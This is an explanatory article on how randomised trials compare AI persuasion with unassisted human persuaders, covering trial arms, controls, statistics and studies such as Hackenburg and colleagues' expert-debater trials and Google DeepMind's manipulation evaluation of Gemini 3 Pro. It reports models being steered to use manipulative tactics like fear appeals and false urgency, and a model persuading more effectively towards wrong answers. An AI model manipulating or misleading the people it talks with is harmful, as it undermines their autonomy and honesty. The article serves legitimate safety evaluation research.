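# Trials of AI persuasion against an unassisted human baseline: how they are designed, run and analysed

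## What these trials measure

A trial of AI persuasion against an unassisted human baseline is a randomised experiment. It compares how much people change their minds when an AI model takes part in persuading them with how much they do when a human persuades them without AI. The models are large language models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, which generate text, and the persuasion usually happens in writing, often in a chat window. University researchers run these trials, sometimes with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, to find out whether such models could shift votes, donations or beliefs more effectively than the people who do that work now.

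In an invented example of the basic design, a research team recruits 1,200 adults online and asks each to rate the statement "the government should charge drivers by the mile" from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). Software randomly assigns 300 people to each of four types of text conversation. After the conversation, everyone rates the statement again. The people whose ratings the team records are the *persuadees*. The *persuader* tries to change their views, and may be a person, a model, or a person with access to a model.

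Each group of persuadees is an *arm* of the trial. In the *unassisted arm*, human persuaders work without any AI help. In the *assisted arm*, a human persuader uses a model, perhaps to find facts or draft replies, but still communicates with the persuadee. In the *model-only arm*, the model talks with the persuadee. The remaining 300 people are an *active control*. They chat about gardening, and nobody tries to persuade them of anything. This arm measures how much answers change just from spending 15 minutes in a chat and answering the same question twice.

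Suppose the average rating rises by 1 point in the active control, 8 in the unassisted arm, 10 in the assisted arm and 13 in the model-only arm. One point on a 0 to 100 scale is one *percentage point*, or pp. Net of the control, then, unassisted humans moved people by 7 pp, assisted humans by 9 pp and the model by 12 pp. The quantity of interest is the *persuasion delta*:

persuasion delta = average effect in a model-involved arm − average effect in the unassisted arm

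The difference from the unassisted human baseline is 2 pp for assisted humans and 5 pp for the model alone. The control cancels out of this subtraction, since (13 − 1) − (8 − 1) = 13 − 8, but the team still needs it to know whether the humans or the model persuaded anyone.

Random assignment lets the team attribute these differences to the persuader. If participants chose their own partner, those who picked the model might already differ from the others in age, trust in technology or openness to the policy. Random assignment makes the arms alike on average at the start, and the team can use statistics to quantify the imbalance that remains by chance.

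The usual way to express that luck is a *95% confidence interval* (CI), a range computed so that, over many repeated trials, 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. If individual changes in rating have a standard deviation of 20 points, arms of 300 give each delta an interval of about 3.2 pp either side. The model's delta of 5 pp then has an interval from 1.8 to 8.2, which is decent evidence of an advantage. The assisted arm's 2 pp has one from −1.2 to 5.2, and the team can't tell whether the model helped its human users at all. (Even this is a little optimistic, because it treats persuadees who shared a persuader as unrelated.)

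### What counts as persuasion

A trial needs a definition of persuasion that researchers can score. In *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of the experimental literature, Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) define it as an intentional attempt to change someone's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a specified direction, with the result measured by the effect on that person. Because the direction is fixed beforehand, a participant who moves the opposite way counts against the persuader. Because the result is measured in the recipient, a text that seems persuasive scores nothing unless someone's answer changes.

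This notion of persuasion is deliberately broad. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, separate rational persuasion, which works openly through reasons and evidence, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. They treat deception as manipulation through false beliefs. They use "persuasion" for all of these, partly because a person or model told to change someone's opinion will probably mix methods, and partly because the line between them blurs in practice, as when someone presents only the facts that help their case.

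A rise of 12 pp could therefore reflect good arguments, invented statistics or both. Some designs can partly separate them. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used quiz questions with checkable answers and told persuaders on each question whether to push the right answer or the wrong one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed human persuaders by 3.5 points when pushing right answers and by 10.3 points when pushing wrong ones. Attitudes to road pricing can't be marked right or wrong, so a trial like the invented example can't make this comparison.

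### Why the human arm has to be in the same trial

A model's effect against a control shows that the model can persuade. It doesn't show what the model adds. In the example, 7 of the model's 12 points would also have come from a person with a keyboard, and a campaign that already has such people gains only the other 5 per conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, make a similar point about possible benefits, which they say depend on how AI persuasion compares with whatever it displaces. (Where it displaces nothing, because no human would have had the conversation, the comparison with the control is the more relevant one.)

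Human persuaders are expensive to recruit and schedule, but if a trial runs only the model and takes the human figure from another study, the delta depends on which humans that study tested. Across the groups that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, from random online workers to coached champion debaters, the human effect ranged from 4.7 to 9.7 pp. With the invented model's effect of 12 pp, the delta would be 7.3 pp using the lowest human figure and 2.3 pp using the highest.

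Trial results depend on more than the choice of persuaders. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between models and humans (a standardised effect of 0.02, where 0.2 is conventionally considered small). But about 76% of the variation between the results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Some studies measured agreement on a five-point scale, others measured support for a policy on a 101-point scale, and one measured the share of quiz answers that matched those the persuader argued for. The studies also differed in domain, model and format. An average near zero across such different studies is weak evidence that models and humans are equally persuasive, and a human score taken from one of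 them would still reflect that study's circumstances.

In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues warn that an outdated reference point can make a comparison unrealistic. They interviewed 16 people who had run randomised studies of AI's effects on human performance, and one said that comparison over time was very difficult because participants become more used to language models within six months.

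The remedy is a *paired baseline*, an unassisted human arm that runs alongside the model arms, on the same task and with the same pool of persuadees. In the strict form, the same persuaders work both unassisted and with the model. Paskov and colleagues would call a paired baseline a "control condition", their term for a comparison group within a study, because they reserve "baseline" for reference points used across studies.

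A human arm run at the same time as the AI arm can still be a poor baseline. Liu and colleagues point out that unmotivated human persuaders may inflate a model's apparent superiority, so they paid their persuaders for success. The meaning of a 5 pp delta therefore depends on whether the human persuaders were bored volunteers or people working for a bonus.

### Beating a human, helping a human, training a model

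The term "AI persuasion" covers three questions: whether a model is more persuasive than a human, whether a model makes a human more persuasive, and whether extra training makes a model more persuasive. People often cite evidence on one of these questions as if it settled another.

Most published trials compare the model-only arm with the unassisted arm to test whether a model is more persuasive than a human. Liu and colleagues recruited 1,242 people and made 354 of them persuaders. The other 888 took a ten-question quiz, either alone, in a live chat with a human persuader, or in a live chat with Claude. Those paired with Claude chose the answer their persuader was pushing 67.5% of the time, against 59.9% for those paired with a human, a difference of 7.61 percentage points (95% CI 4.66 to 10.56). The human persuaders were not allowed to use a model, so the study doesn't show how persuasive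 a human with Claude's help would have been.

That requires an assisted arm, which far fewer studies have. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) come close in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. They had the same writers produce one paragraph of political opinion on their own and then edit an AI-generated one until it reflected their view. Separate readers, who did not know which kind they were reading, moved 1.41 points further towards the writer's position on a 0 to 100 scale after the AI-assisted paragraphs than after the unaided ones. The advantage was 2.87 points where the AI had most changed how the writer came across, and was not significant where the AI had changed this little.

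This result is useful, but the setup differs from an assisted arm in a live trial. The writers were explaining their opinions and had not been told to persuade anyone. They also changed the AI's draft only 23% of the time, so much of the "assisted" text was the model's own. When people pass on a model's words unchanged, the assisted arm is nearly the same as the model-only arm. In an experiment by Bai and colleagues, described by Noels and colleagues, people picked the most persuasive of several AI drafts, and their picks did no better, statistically, than the model's raw output. That is evidence about what a human adds to a model, which is a separate question from how much a model helps a human.

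Trials measure the effect of training by comparing two models. One arm uses a *generic scaffold*, an off-the-shelf model steered only by instructions, tools or simple surrounding software. The other, the *fine-tuned arm*, uses a model trained further to make it more persuasive. Noels and colleagues cite a large 2025 experiment in which such training let a smaller open-source model match or outperform a much larger leading one. This comparison doesn't require a human persuader, and if the trial includes one, the human arm cancels out when one delta is subtracted from the other. A fine-tuned model could therefore outperform its generic version by 3 pp and still be less persuasive than an ordinary human.

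The answer to one of these questions cannot be inferred from the answer to another. In the invented trial, the model alone beat the humans by 5 pp, while humans with access to it gained perhaps 2 pp. Those with access may have ignored the model's suggestions or lost time reading them.

### From single messages to live conversation

A persuasion experiment can take only a minute or two, with the persuadee reading one message and giving a rating. *Long-format* trials use live exchanges of several turns that last roughly ten minutes or more, and some contact persuadees again later. In the attitude experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations ran for 2 to 10 turns, where a turn is one message from the persuadee and the reply to it. The medians were 6 turns and 14 minutes, and a follow-up survey took place 5 to 10 months later.

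The evidence is mixed on whether conversation is more persuasive than a static message, even though a persuader in a live exchange can respond to a person's actual objection. Noels and colleagues describe one large experiment in which dialogue with a model was substantially more persuasive than a static message, and two others in which it was no better. It seems safest to treat the two formats as different tasks and not to apply a delta measured in one to the other.

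Research on language models began mostly with single messages, which are easier to test. Early studies compared GPT-3's vaccination appeals with those of the US public health authorities, and its propaganda articles with human-written ones. Live trials followed, and in 2024 Costello and colleagues reported that a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo cut belief in conspiracy theories by about 21%, though they had no human persuader for comparison. Salvi and colleagues then tested GPT-4 and human opponents in the same live debates. They found the two about equally persuasive, except that GPT-4 did better when it had some personal information about the other side. Liu and colleagues added payment for success in 2025, and by 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues were recruiting professional canvassers and debating champions.

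Over those years the reported results moved from rough parity towards a clear advantage for the model. This shift can't be attributed to the change of format alone, because the models changed too. Of the seven studies in the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues, whose search ended in May 2025, four used single messages, and three of those tested GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. All three live studies used GPT-4 or a later Claude model.

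### The link to "uplift" studies

AI safety researchers use a similar design, the *human uplift study*. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, quotes the usual definition, under which such a study measures how far access to a general-purpose model changes people's performance on a task, relative to the tools they already have, such as internet search. Comparing an AI-assisted arm with an unassisted arm fits this definition, with persuasion as the task and the change in the other person's views as the measure of performance. A model-only arm doesn't fit, because the model replaces the human persuader instead of assisting them.

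The two kinds of study also tend to differ in size. The 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, and many dealt with biology, where each participant may need days of supervised work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes that pursuing statistical power makes no sense in uplift studies, and recommends detailed description of what participants do. That may be right for laboratory work, but it transfers poorly to persuasion, where a rating takes seconds to collect and detecting a difference of a few points requires hundreds of people in each arm.

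The word "uplift" has critics. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for studies of this type, avoids it as a main label for two reasons. The term presupposes that AI access improves performance, which can bias how researchers design, analyse and report a study. It also conflates separate research questions, because some communities use it for dangerous capabilities in the hands of bad actors and others for ordinary productivity. Paskov and colleagues keep the term but concede in a footnote that it is a misnomer, because not every such study finds an improvement.

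*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tabulates trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Their results range from no significant difference in two 2024 trials to novices becoming about four times as accurate in a 2026 trial.

The guidelines recommend the term "treatment effect", which can be positive, negative or zero, and naming the design in full. For the assisted arm of the invented trial, the full name would be a randomised trial estimating how giving human persuaders a model affects adults' support for road pricing, compared with human persuaders working alone. "Persuasion delta" is shorter and equally neutral. For example, if the model's suggestions had slowed its users down and reduced their effect on support by 2 percentage points, the delta would be −2 pp.

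## Choosing the arms and the control condition

To test whether models outperform human persuaders, help them, or improve with further training, a team would need five arms: no persuasion, an unassisted human, an assisted human, a model with a generic scaffold, and a fine-tuned model. None of the trials described so far ran all five. Human persuaders are paid by the hour, fine-tuning takes data and engineers, and each arm needs a few hundred persuadees. Most teams have to drop some questions, and it helps to list which two arms to compare for each question.

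| Question | Comparison | Cost of leaving an arm out |
|---|---|---|
| Did the human persuaders change anyone's mind? | Unassisted human − no persuasion | Without the no-persuasion arm, the team knows how humans and models compare, but not whether either persuaded anyone. |
| Does a model make human persuaders more effective? | Assisted human − unassisted human | Without the assisted arm, the trial covers models that replace people and gives no evidence about people who use them. |
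| Is an off-the-shelf model more persuasive than a person? | Generic scaffold − unassisted human | Without the unassisted arm, there is no persuasion delta for any model arm. |
| Is a specially trained model more persuasive than a person? | Fine-tuned model − unassisted human | Without the fine-tuned arm, the trial may understate what a well-resourced persuader could do. |
| Did the extra training help? | Fine-tuned model − generic scaffold | Without the generic arm, the team can't separate the effect of the training from that of the underlying model. |
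| Does the person add anything to the model? | Assisted human − generic scaffold | Without the generic arm, a gain in the assisted arm could come entirely from model text that people passed on unchanged. |

Some comparisons between arms are valid only if both arms use the same model. If the assisted arm uses Claude and the generic arm uses a GPT model, the difference in their results reflects both the human contribution and the difference between the models. The same problem arises when a fine-tuned arm is built on a different model from the generic arm.

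The unassisted arm is usually the most expensive, but this kind of trial can't do without it. Which other arms to include depends on who the trial is for. A charity deciding whether to give its fundraisers a chatbot needs the assisted arm and can skip fine-tuning. An agency worried about influence campaigns run without human persuaders might include a fine-tuned model and drop the assisted arm. The no-persuasion arm seems the easiest to cut, because it doesn't affect the persuasion delta.

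### Why the control cancels, and why to keep it

The control dropped out of the delta in the invented road-pricing trial, and the same holds for any trial with a single control arm. With M, H and C for the average change in the model, unassisted and control arms,

(M − C) − (H − C) = M − H

In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI moved persuadees 12.9 percentage points more than the control did. Random online workers, the least prepared of the human groups, moved them 4.7 points more than the control, so the AI's advantage over these workers was 8.2 points (95% CI 6.7 to 9.7).

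Chance error in the control arm cancels too. In the same team's fundraising experiment, persuadees decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children, and only 341 of the 2,888 were in the control arm. Compared with the control arm, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pp of the bonus (16.6 to 26.0) and professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pp (1.5 to 11.6). Treating these estimates as independent would give their difference an interval of about ±6.9 pp. The reported difference of 14.7 pp has an interval of only ±3.4 pp, because both estimates include the same error from the control arm and subtraction removes it. Readers should therefore judge the difference by its own interval, not by how much the two intervals against the control overlap.

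A small control arm is reasonable if the main result is the difference between the AI and human arms. But it makes it harder to tell whether the humans persuaded anyone, and the lower end of the canvassers' interval is close to zero.

Having no control is riskier. Suppose the human persuaders irritate people and push them 3 pp the wrong way, while the model has no effect. The delta is 3 pp in the model's favour, although the model has persuaded nobody. Something a little like this happened when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again months later. The AI was still 1.5 pp ahead of the humans, but comparison with the control showed that the humans no longer had a detectable effect (0.4 pp, −1.1 to 1.9). Ratios need a control as well. The claim that AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers comes from dividing 21.3 by 6.6, and both figures are measured relative to what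 people gave without an appeal.

The cancelling also depends on both effects having the same control. If the model's effect comes from a study with control C₁ and the human effect from a study with control C₂, then

(M − C₁) − (H − C₂) = (M − H) + (C₂ − C₁)

and the leftover term can be large. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), conversations with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 pp more than a static 200-word message by the same model, an advantage of 41%. Those two figures imply that the message alone moved people by about 7.2 pp and the conversation by about 10.1 pp, relative to no persuasion. A reader who mistook 2.94 pp for the whole effect of the model, and subtracted the 4.7 pp that Hackenburg's online workers achieved, would conclude that GPT-4o was 1.8 pp less persuasive than a random stranger.

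### What people in the control arm should do

The simplest control is no conversation. People rate the statement, answer some other questions and rate it again, which measures any change that comes from answering twice. But people in the persuasion arms have also spent a quarter of an hour typing to somebody, so those arms differ from the control in more than persuasion. *DeliberationBench* (2026) tested how discussions with six models shifted people's views of policy proposals. Six of its twelve topics concerned how chatbots and people interact, so using a chatbot might teach someone enough to change their answer. A quarter of the participants were therefore assigned to a control condition in which they had a short chat with the model about travel.

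A neutral chat like this keeps the interface and the activity roughly constant, in the spirit of *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, which recommends giving every arm an identical interface apart from the AI assistance. The topic also needs to be neutral for the participants. *Just the Facts* (2026), a trial of whether AI dialogue reduces belief in conspiracy theories, randomly assigned control participants to discuss the American medical system, firefighters, or cats versus dogs. Using several topics limits the effect on the results if one of them turns out not to be neutral. The medical system, for example, may well not be neutral for someone who believes a conspiracy theory about vaccines.

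Even in trials with human persuaders, the control is usually a neutral chat with a model. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, used ChatGPT-4o. The unassisted arm then differs from the control in two ways, because participants talk to a person and that person is trying to persuade them. A neutral chat with human partners would separate the two effects, but the team would have to pay those partners. This is probably not worth the money unless the human effect is itself a main result, because the control cancels out of the difference between the AI and human effects.

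A control condition can also keep the topic the same and remove only the attempt to persuade. Walter (2026) used this design in an economics dissertation, *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems*, with 814 Americans whose initial views on US support for Ukraine were all off the midpoint of a seven-point scale. Each spent six minutes with a GPT-4o chatbot. In the treatment arm, it argued for the midpoint, which meant keeping support at its current level. In the control arm, it discussed the war but was told to validate the person's opinion and avoid changing it. The average distance from the midpoint fell from 2.04 to 1.60 scale points in the treatment arm and from 2.05 to 2.00 in the control arm, so the treatment group finished 0.40 points, or 20%, closer to the midpoint than the control group.

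This control separates the effect of arguing from the effect of talking about Ukraine. Walter acknowledges that validation may strengthen existing views, which would inflate the measured effect. The control group's average barely moved, so there is no sign that views in the group hardened overall, but they might have moved further towards the middle without the validation.

Static text that argues for something is a poor choice for the no-persuasion arm because it can persuade; GPT-4o's message had an effect of 7.2 pp. It is more useful as an extra arm, to test whether conversation adds anything to the arguments. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that conversation was more persuasive than static text for both models tested, by 3.60 pp (52%) for GPT-4.5.

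### Google DeepMind's evaluation with information cards

One-sided information cards are a form of static text. The largest study to use them as its baseline, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), had no human persuaders. It tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine studies, one for each combination of three domains (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India).

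Participants first gave their view on a 0 to 100 scale. In finance, they chose how to split a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in health, they indicated which of two supplements they preferred. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The policy cards looked like summaries of opinions from search results, the finance cards like analysts' comments, and the health cards like reviews from a focus group. The other participants had a conversation of at least five turns with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side.

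In one model arm, *explicit steering*, the model was instructed to use particular manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In the other, *non-explicit steering*, it had the same kind of goal but no instruction to manipulate, and it was instructed not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.

Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as *strengthened* if someone who started neutral or on the favoured side moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale. They counted it as *flipped* if someone who started on the other side crossed the midpoint. They also offered participants two kinds of action. One was a commitment in principle: signing a petition, or asking to consult a financial or health adviser. The other involved giving up or risking bonus money, by donating it, investing it or exchanging it for a trial of the supplement. (The non-profits,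 funds and supplements were fictitious, as participants learned in a debriefing.)

The table gives the results as *odds ratios* with 95% confidence intervals. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who showed it divided by the number who didn't, and the odds ratio is the odds in a model arm divided by the odds in the card arm. A ratio of 1 means the model did no better than the cards. In finance, for example, 316 of 644 people strengthened their view under explicit steering, compared with 99 of 588 who read cards, so the odds ratio is (316/328) ÷ (99/489) = 4.76.

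| Domain | Outcome | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Belief strengthened | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) |
| Public policy | Belief flipped | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) |
| Public policy | Commitment in principle | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) |
| Public policy | Commitment of money | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) |
| Finance | Belief strengthened | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) |
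| Finance | Belief flipped | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) |
| Finance | Commitment in principle | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) |
| Finance | Commitment of money | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) |
| Health | Belief strengthened | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) |
| Health | Belief flipped | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) |
| Health | Commitment in principle | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) |
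| Health | Commitment of money | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) |

In policy and finance, the model changed beliefs more than the cards did under either kind of steering. The effects on behaviour were smaller and less consistent. Under explicit steering, about 40% of people in the model arm of the policy studies signed the petition, against 34% of those who read cards, but the increase in donations could be due to chance. In finance, 62% of the model arm invested bonus money, against 52% of the card arm, but requests for advice did not clearly increase. In health, the model had no clear effect on behaviour, and under non-explicit steering it strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did.

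In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, King (2026) highlights that the model was least effective on health. Judging by the raw counts, much of this seems to be due to the cards. Under explicit steering, 59% of eligible people strengthened their view in health, compared with 49% in finance. With the cards, 58% did so in health but only 17% in finance, so the odds ratio is near 1 in health and almost 5 in finance. Akbulut and colleagues raise this possibility, and suggest that focus-group reviews may have appealed to people more than analysts' views or search results did. The cards can't be the whole explanation, because participants also rated the health chatbot as less knowledgeable and more repetitive. But the ranking of domains depends partly on how good the cards were.

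The comparison between the two kinds of steering doesn't have this problem. Dividing one odds ratio by the other cancels out the card control, just as subtracting one delta from another cancels out a shared control. For strengthened beliefs in finance, the result is 4.76 ÷ 3.53 = 1.35. In policy, the team also counted manipulative tactics, which appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering, but none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two arms. Instructions to manipulate did make a detectable difference to strengthened beliefs in finance and to both belief measures in health.

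Cards are a sensible stand-in for the one-sided material people find when they look something up, so they are arguably a better baseline than a chat about cats for measuring what a persuasive chatbot adds to that material. They aren't a no-persuasion control, because they lean the same way as the model and evidently change some minds, so the ratios probably understate the model's total effect. The comparison also doesn't isolate manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that talking to the model let people engage more deeply with the technical details of the investment task, so some of the finance effect may come from explanation.

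Cards can't substitute for a human persuader, who can answer objections, notice hesitation and apply social pressure, but who types slowly and may know little about index funds. Nobody knows whether people would have done better or worse than the cards at these tasks, so an odds ratio of 4.76 is compatible with the model being far better than humans or only as good. Google DeepMind uses these evaluations in its safety testing and has released the materials, so another team could add a human arm. That team would need to run the human and model arms together in each country, because results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

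### A chatbot, human persuaders and a page of text

Walter's second experiment, in August 2025, used both a static text and human persuaders, which allows a rare direct comparison of the two. Participants rated the statement that the US should reduce the number of immigrants it admits each year. The experiment again used a seven-point scale and excluded anyone who began at the midpoint. The aim was to move participants towards the middle. The analysis included 287 people who chatted with GPT-4o, 283 who chatted with another participant from the opposite side of the scale, and 277 who read a text. The human persuaders earned a $1 bonus if they changed their partner's opinion. All three arms drew on the same set of arguments, although the chatbot and the human persuaders could choose among them and add their own.

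| Arm | Change in distance from the midpoint (scale points) | 95% CI |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | −0.144 | −0.261 to −0.027 |
| Human persuader | −0.095 | −0.223 to 0.032 |
| Static text | −0.243 | −0.364 to −0.121 |

The text did best numerically, but none of the differences in final distance between the arms was statistically significant. Whether the chatbot or the humans did better depends on the calculation. People moved 0.049 points further towards the middle with the chatbot than with a human, but the chatbot group finished 0.024 points further from the middle because it had started further out. Walter concludes that the chatbot performed on par with the humans, which fairly describes the averages. However, the standard errors of the two changes imply an interval of roughly −0.12 to 0.22 points for the chatbot's advantage. The chatbot's whole effect was only 0.144 points, so the trial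 could easily have missed a difference that mattered.

For the same reason, it doesn't justify using text as a substitute for human persuaders in other trials. The arms also differed before the conversations began. The recruitment platform required Walter to tell people in the human arm that they would be talking to a person, and these people already reported warmer feelings towards those who disagreed with them (57 out of 100, against 48 in the other arms). Their initial opinions on immigration did not differ in this way.

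People enjoyed the chatbot more than the other two formats and felt it addressed their individual concerns better, but it wasn't more persuasive. It also didn't make them more generous to the other side. When participants could share a dollar with someone of the opposite opinion, they gave 20 to 25 cents on average in every arm.

The experiment has no neutral arm, and Walter warns against reading the changes within each arm as effects compared with doing nothing. Some movement towards the midpoint can be expected even without persuasion, because the experiment excluded people who started there. Some of those who remain are nearly indifferent and happened to tick 3 or 5 the first time, and a few of them will tick 4, the midpoint, the second time. Nobody is left at the midpoint to offset this by moving outwards. In the Ukraine experiment, which had the same exclusion, the control group moved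 inwards by 0.05 points. A drift of that size on immigration would account for about a third of the chatbot's apparent effect and half of the humans'.

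## Recruiting, paying and preparing the unassisted persuaders

Any weakness in the human arm increases the model's measured lead. Suppose the human persuaders in the road-pricing example would have moved people by 9 pp with a good bonus, but moved them by only 7 pp because nobody offered one. The model's lead is then 5 pp instead of 3 pp, and the extra 2 pp are due to the missing bonus.

Some human persuaders get very little preparation. *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), a University of British Columbia interview with a researcher, describes a study in which 33 participants pretended to be considering a change in their lives, such as going vegan or buying an electric car. Each then chatted with a human persuader or with GPT-4, both of which had been given only general tips. Participants found GPT-4 more persuasive on every topic, although the humans were better at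 asking questions. GPT-4 may well be more persuasive than people given only general tips, but the study is weak evidence about how it compares with people who persuade for a living.

The attitude experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues are the best available evidence on how much the choice of human persuaders matters. Between October 2025 and May 2026, the team had AI models and several classes of human persuader try to persuade people on the same ten UK policy stances, in the same chat window.

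### Population and selection

The choice of recruits depends on whom the human arm should represent. Random online workers can represent ordinary people who argue on the internet, and professional fundraisers can represent the staff a charity might replace with AI. Champion persuaders come closer to the upper limit of what people can do.

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited four groups of unassisted persuaders. The *random laypeople* were 132 users of Prolific, a website where people take part in research for money, which also supplied the persuadees. The 87 *selected laypeople* also came from Prolific, but had qualified through a four-round persuasion tournament. The 56 *elite debaters* included four world champions and eleven continental champions, according to a former competitive debater who discusses the trial in *Gradual disempowerment from AI in competitive debating*. The 19 *professional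 canvassers* came from a UK fundraising firm and had each held a median of about 10,000 conversations over their careers.

Debaters and canvassers qualified through their record in a related activity, while the tournament winners qualified through their performance on something very close to the trial task. People who do well over a few conversations are partly skilled and partly lucky, so using the winners' tournament scores as the human effect would overstate how persuasive they are and understate the delta. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the winners again in new conversations.

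### Pay and bonuses

The canvassers earned £140 an hour, nearly twelve times the £12 or so that persuadees received. The team aimed for about 1,000 completed conversations per human class. At a typical 14 minutes each, these would take about 230 hours and cost over £32,000 at the canvassers' rate, before counting the time they spend waiting for a partner.

An hourly wage gets people to turn up but gives them little reason to try hard. The expert persuaders therefore also competed for cash bonuses of £1,000, and the canvassers had the same tiered prizes as the selected laypeople. But when the bonus is a prize, someone who expects to finish in the middle of the field has little to gain from one more good conversation. The alternative is to pay a small bonus for each success, such as the $1 in Walter's immigration experiment. It's hard to say which works better. The classes of persuader in the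 Hackenburg trial differed in skill and preparation as well as incentives, so comparing their results doesn't show the effect of money alone.

### Preparation, practice and choice of issues

The canvassers received the issues seven days in advance. Notice matters because a model can produce facts about almost any policy on demand, while a person who first sees the topic when the chat opens has to argue from memory.

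Persuaders need practice because those who are still learning to use the chat window will waste their first few conversations, and if those count, they lower the human average. Before the first experiment, each elite debater held about five practice conversations with real persuadees, over about an hour and a half in total. The selected laypeople had already practised in the tournament. Persuaders often held several conversations back to back, which could have tired them, but the team found no decline in their effectiveness as they went on.

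Expert persuaders also chose their issues. This favours the humans, because most people argue better for something they know about or believe. But if the humans pick the easy issues and the model argues whichever issues it is assigned, the delta partly measures the difference between issues. The analysis therefore has to adjust for the issue, as this one did.

Debaters finished their practice without learning how persuasive they had been, and tournament entrants learned only whether they had advanced, so the experts had to guess what was working. The team had, however, instructed the models to provide a lot of information, the strategy that earlier experiments had found most effective. To address this imbalance, the team gave the debaters a coaching tool in its second experiment.

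### What difference the choice of humans made

The AI beat every class, but by quite different amounts.

| Human class | How chosen | AI's lead (pp) | 95% CI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Online recruitment | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Selected laypeople | Four-round tournament | 5.6 | about 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Professional canvassers | Fundraising experience | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |
| Elite debaters | Competitive record | 4.6 | about 3.1 to 6.1 |

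(The intervals marked "about" are approximations. They apply the 1.5-point margin from the random laypeople's result, because the team aimed for a similar number of conversations in every class.)

With the AI unchanged, replacing random laypeople with elite debaters cuts its lead by 3.6 pp, or 44%. But even the smallest lead is well above zero, so weak human persuaders can't fully explain the AI's advantage.

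The other three classes are hard to rank because their confidence intervals overlap so much. Surprisingly, though, the canvassers did no better than laypeople who had won an online tournament. The canvassers moved persuadees 6.9 pp more than the control conversation did (95% CI 5.4 to 8.5), while the selected laypeople's effect works out at about 7.3 pp. Perhaps the tournament was good at finding people who are persuasive in a chat window, or perhaps much of what canvassers know is specific to doorstep conversations, but the trial can't distinguish between these explanations.

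The debaters' 4.6 pp gap comes from pooling three experiments. It compares debaters from the first experiment with AI conversations from all three, and the models changed over that time. Compared only with the AI that ran alongside them, the debaters were 6.0 pp behind. Because this figure uses a paired baseline, it better measures how far those debaters trailed those models. The pooled figure is more convenient for comparing the human classes with each other.

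The AI also persuaded more of the people who initially opposed the stance. Of these, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the classes of human persuader. The difference between AI and human persuaders was 16.5 pp (95% CI 12.9 to 20.1).

The human persuaders lost to the AI even when they used the approaches people are supposed to be good at. In 71% of human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, on the partner's values, or on open questions and careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and the AI's lead over them was 6.0 pp (95% CI 4.4 to 7.6). Persuaders chose their own approach, so this doesn't show what training everyone to listen better would do, but it gives no reason to expect much from it.

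### Coaching the debaters

For the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave elite debaters a coaching tool. Debaters could use it to practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own record, and see what the AI would have said at key moments of a conversation. Before this, none of the persuaders had received feedback on how persuasive they were. The 43 coached debaters then held 1,081 conversations.

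After coaching, the debaters' persuasiveness rose by an estimated 1.0 pp (95% CI −0.5 to 2.5), which is compatible with no improvement. They remained 4.1 pp behind the AI in the same experiment. Even an improvement of 2.5 pp, the top of the interval, would close less than half of the 6.0 pp gap they faced before coaching.

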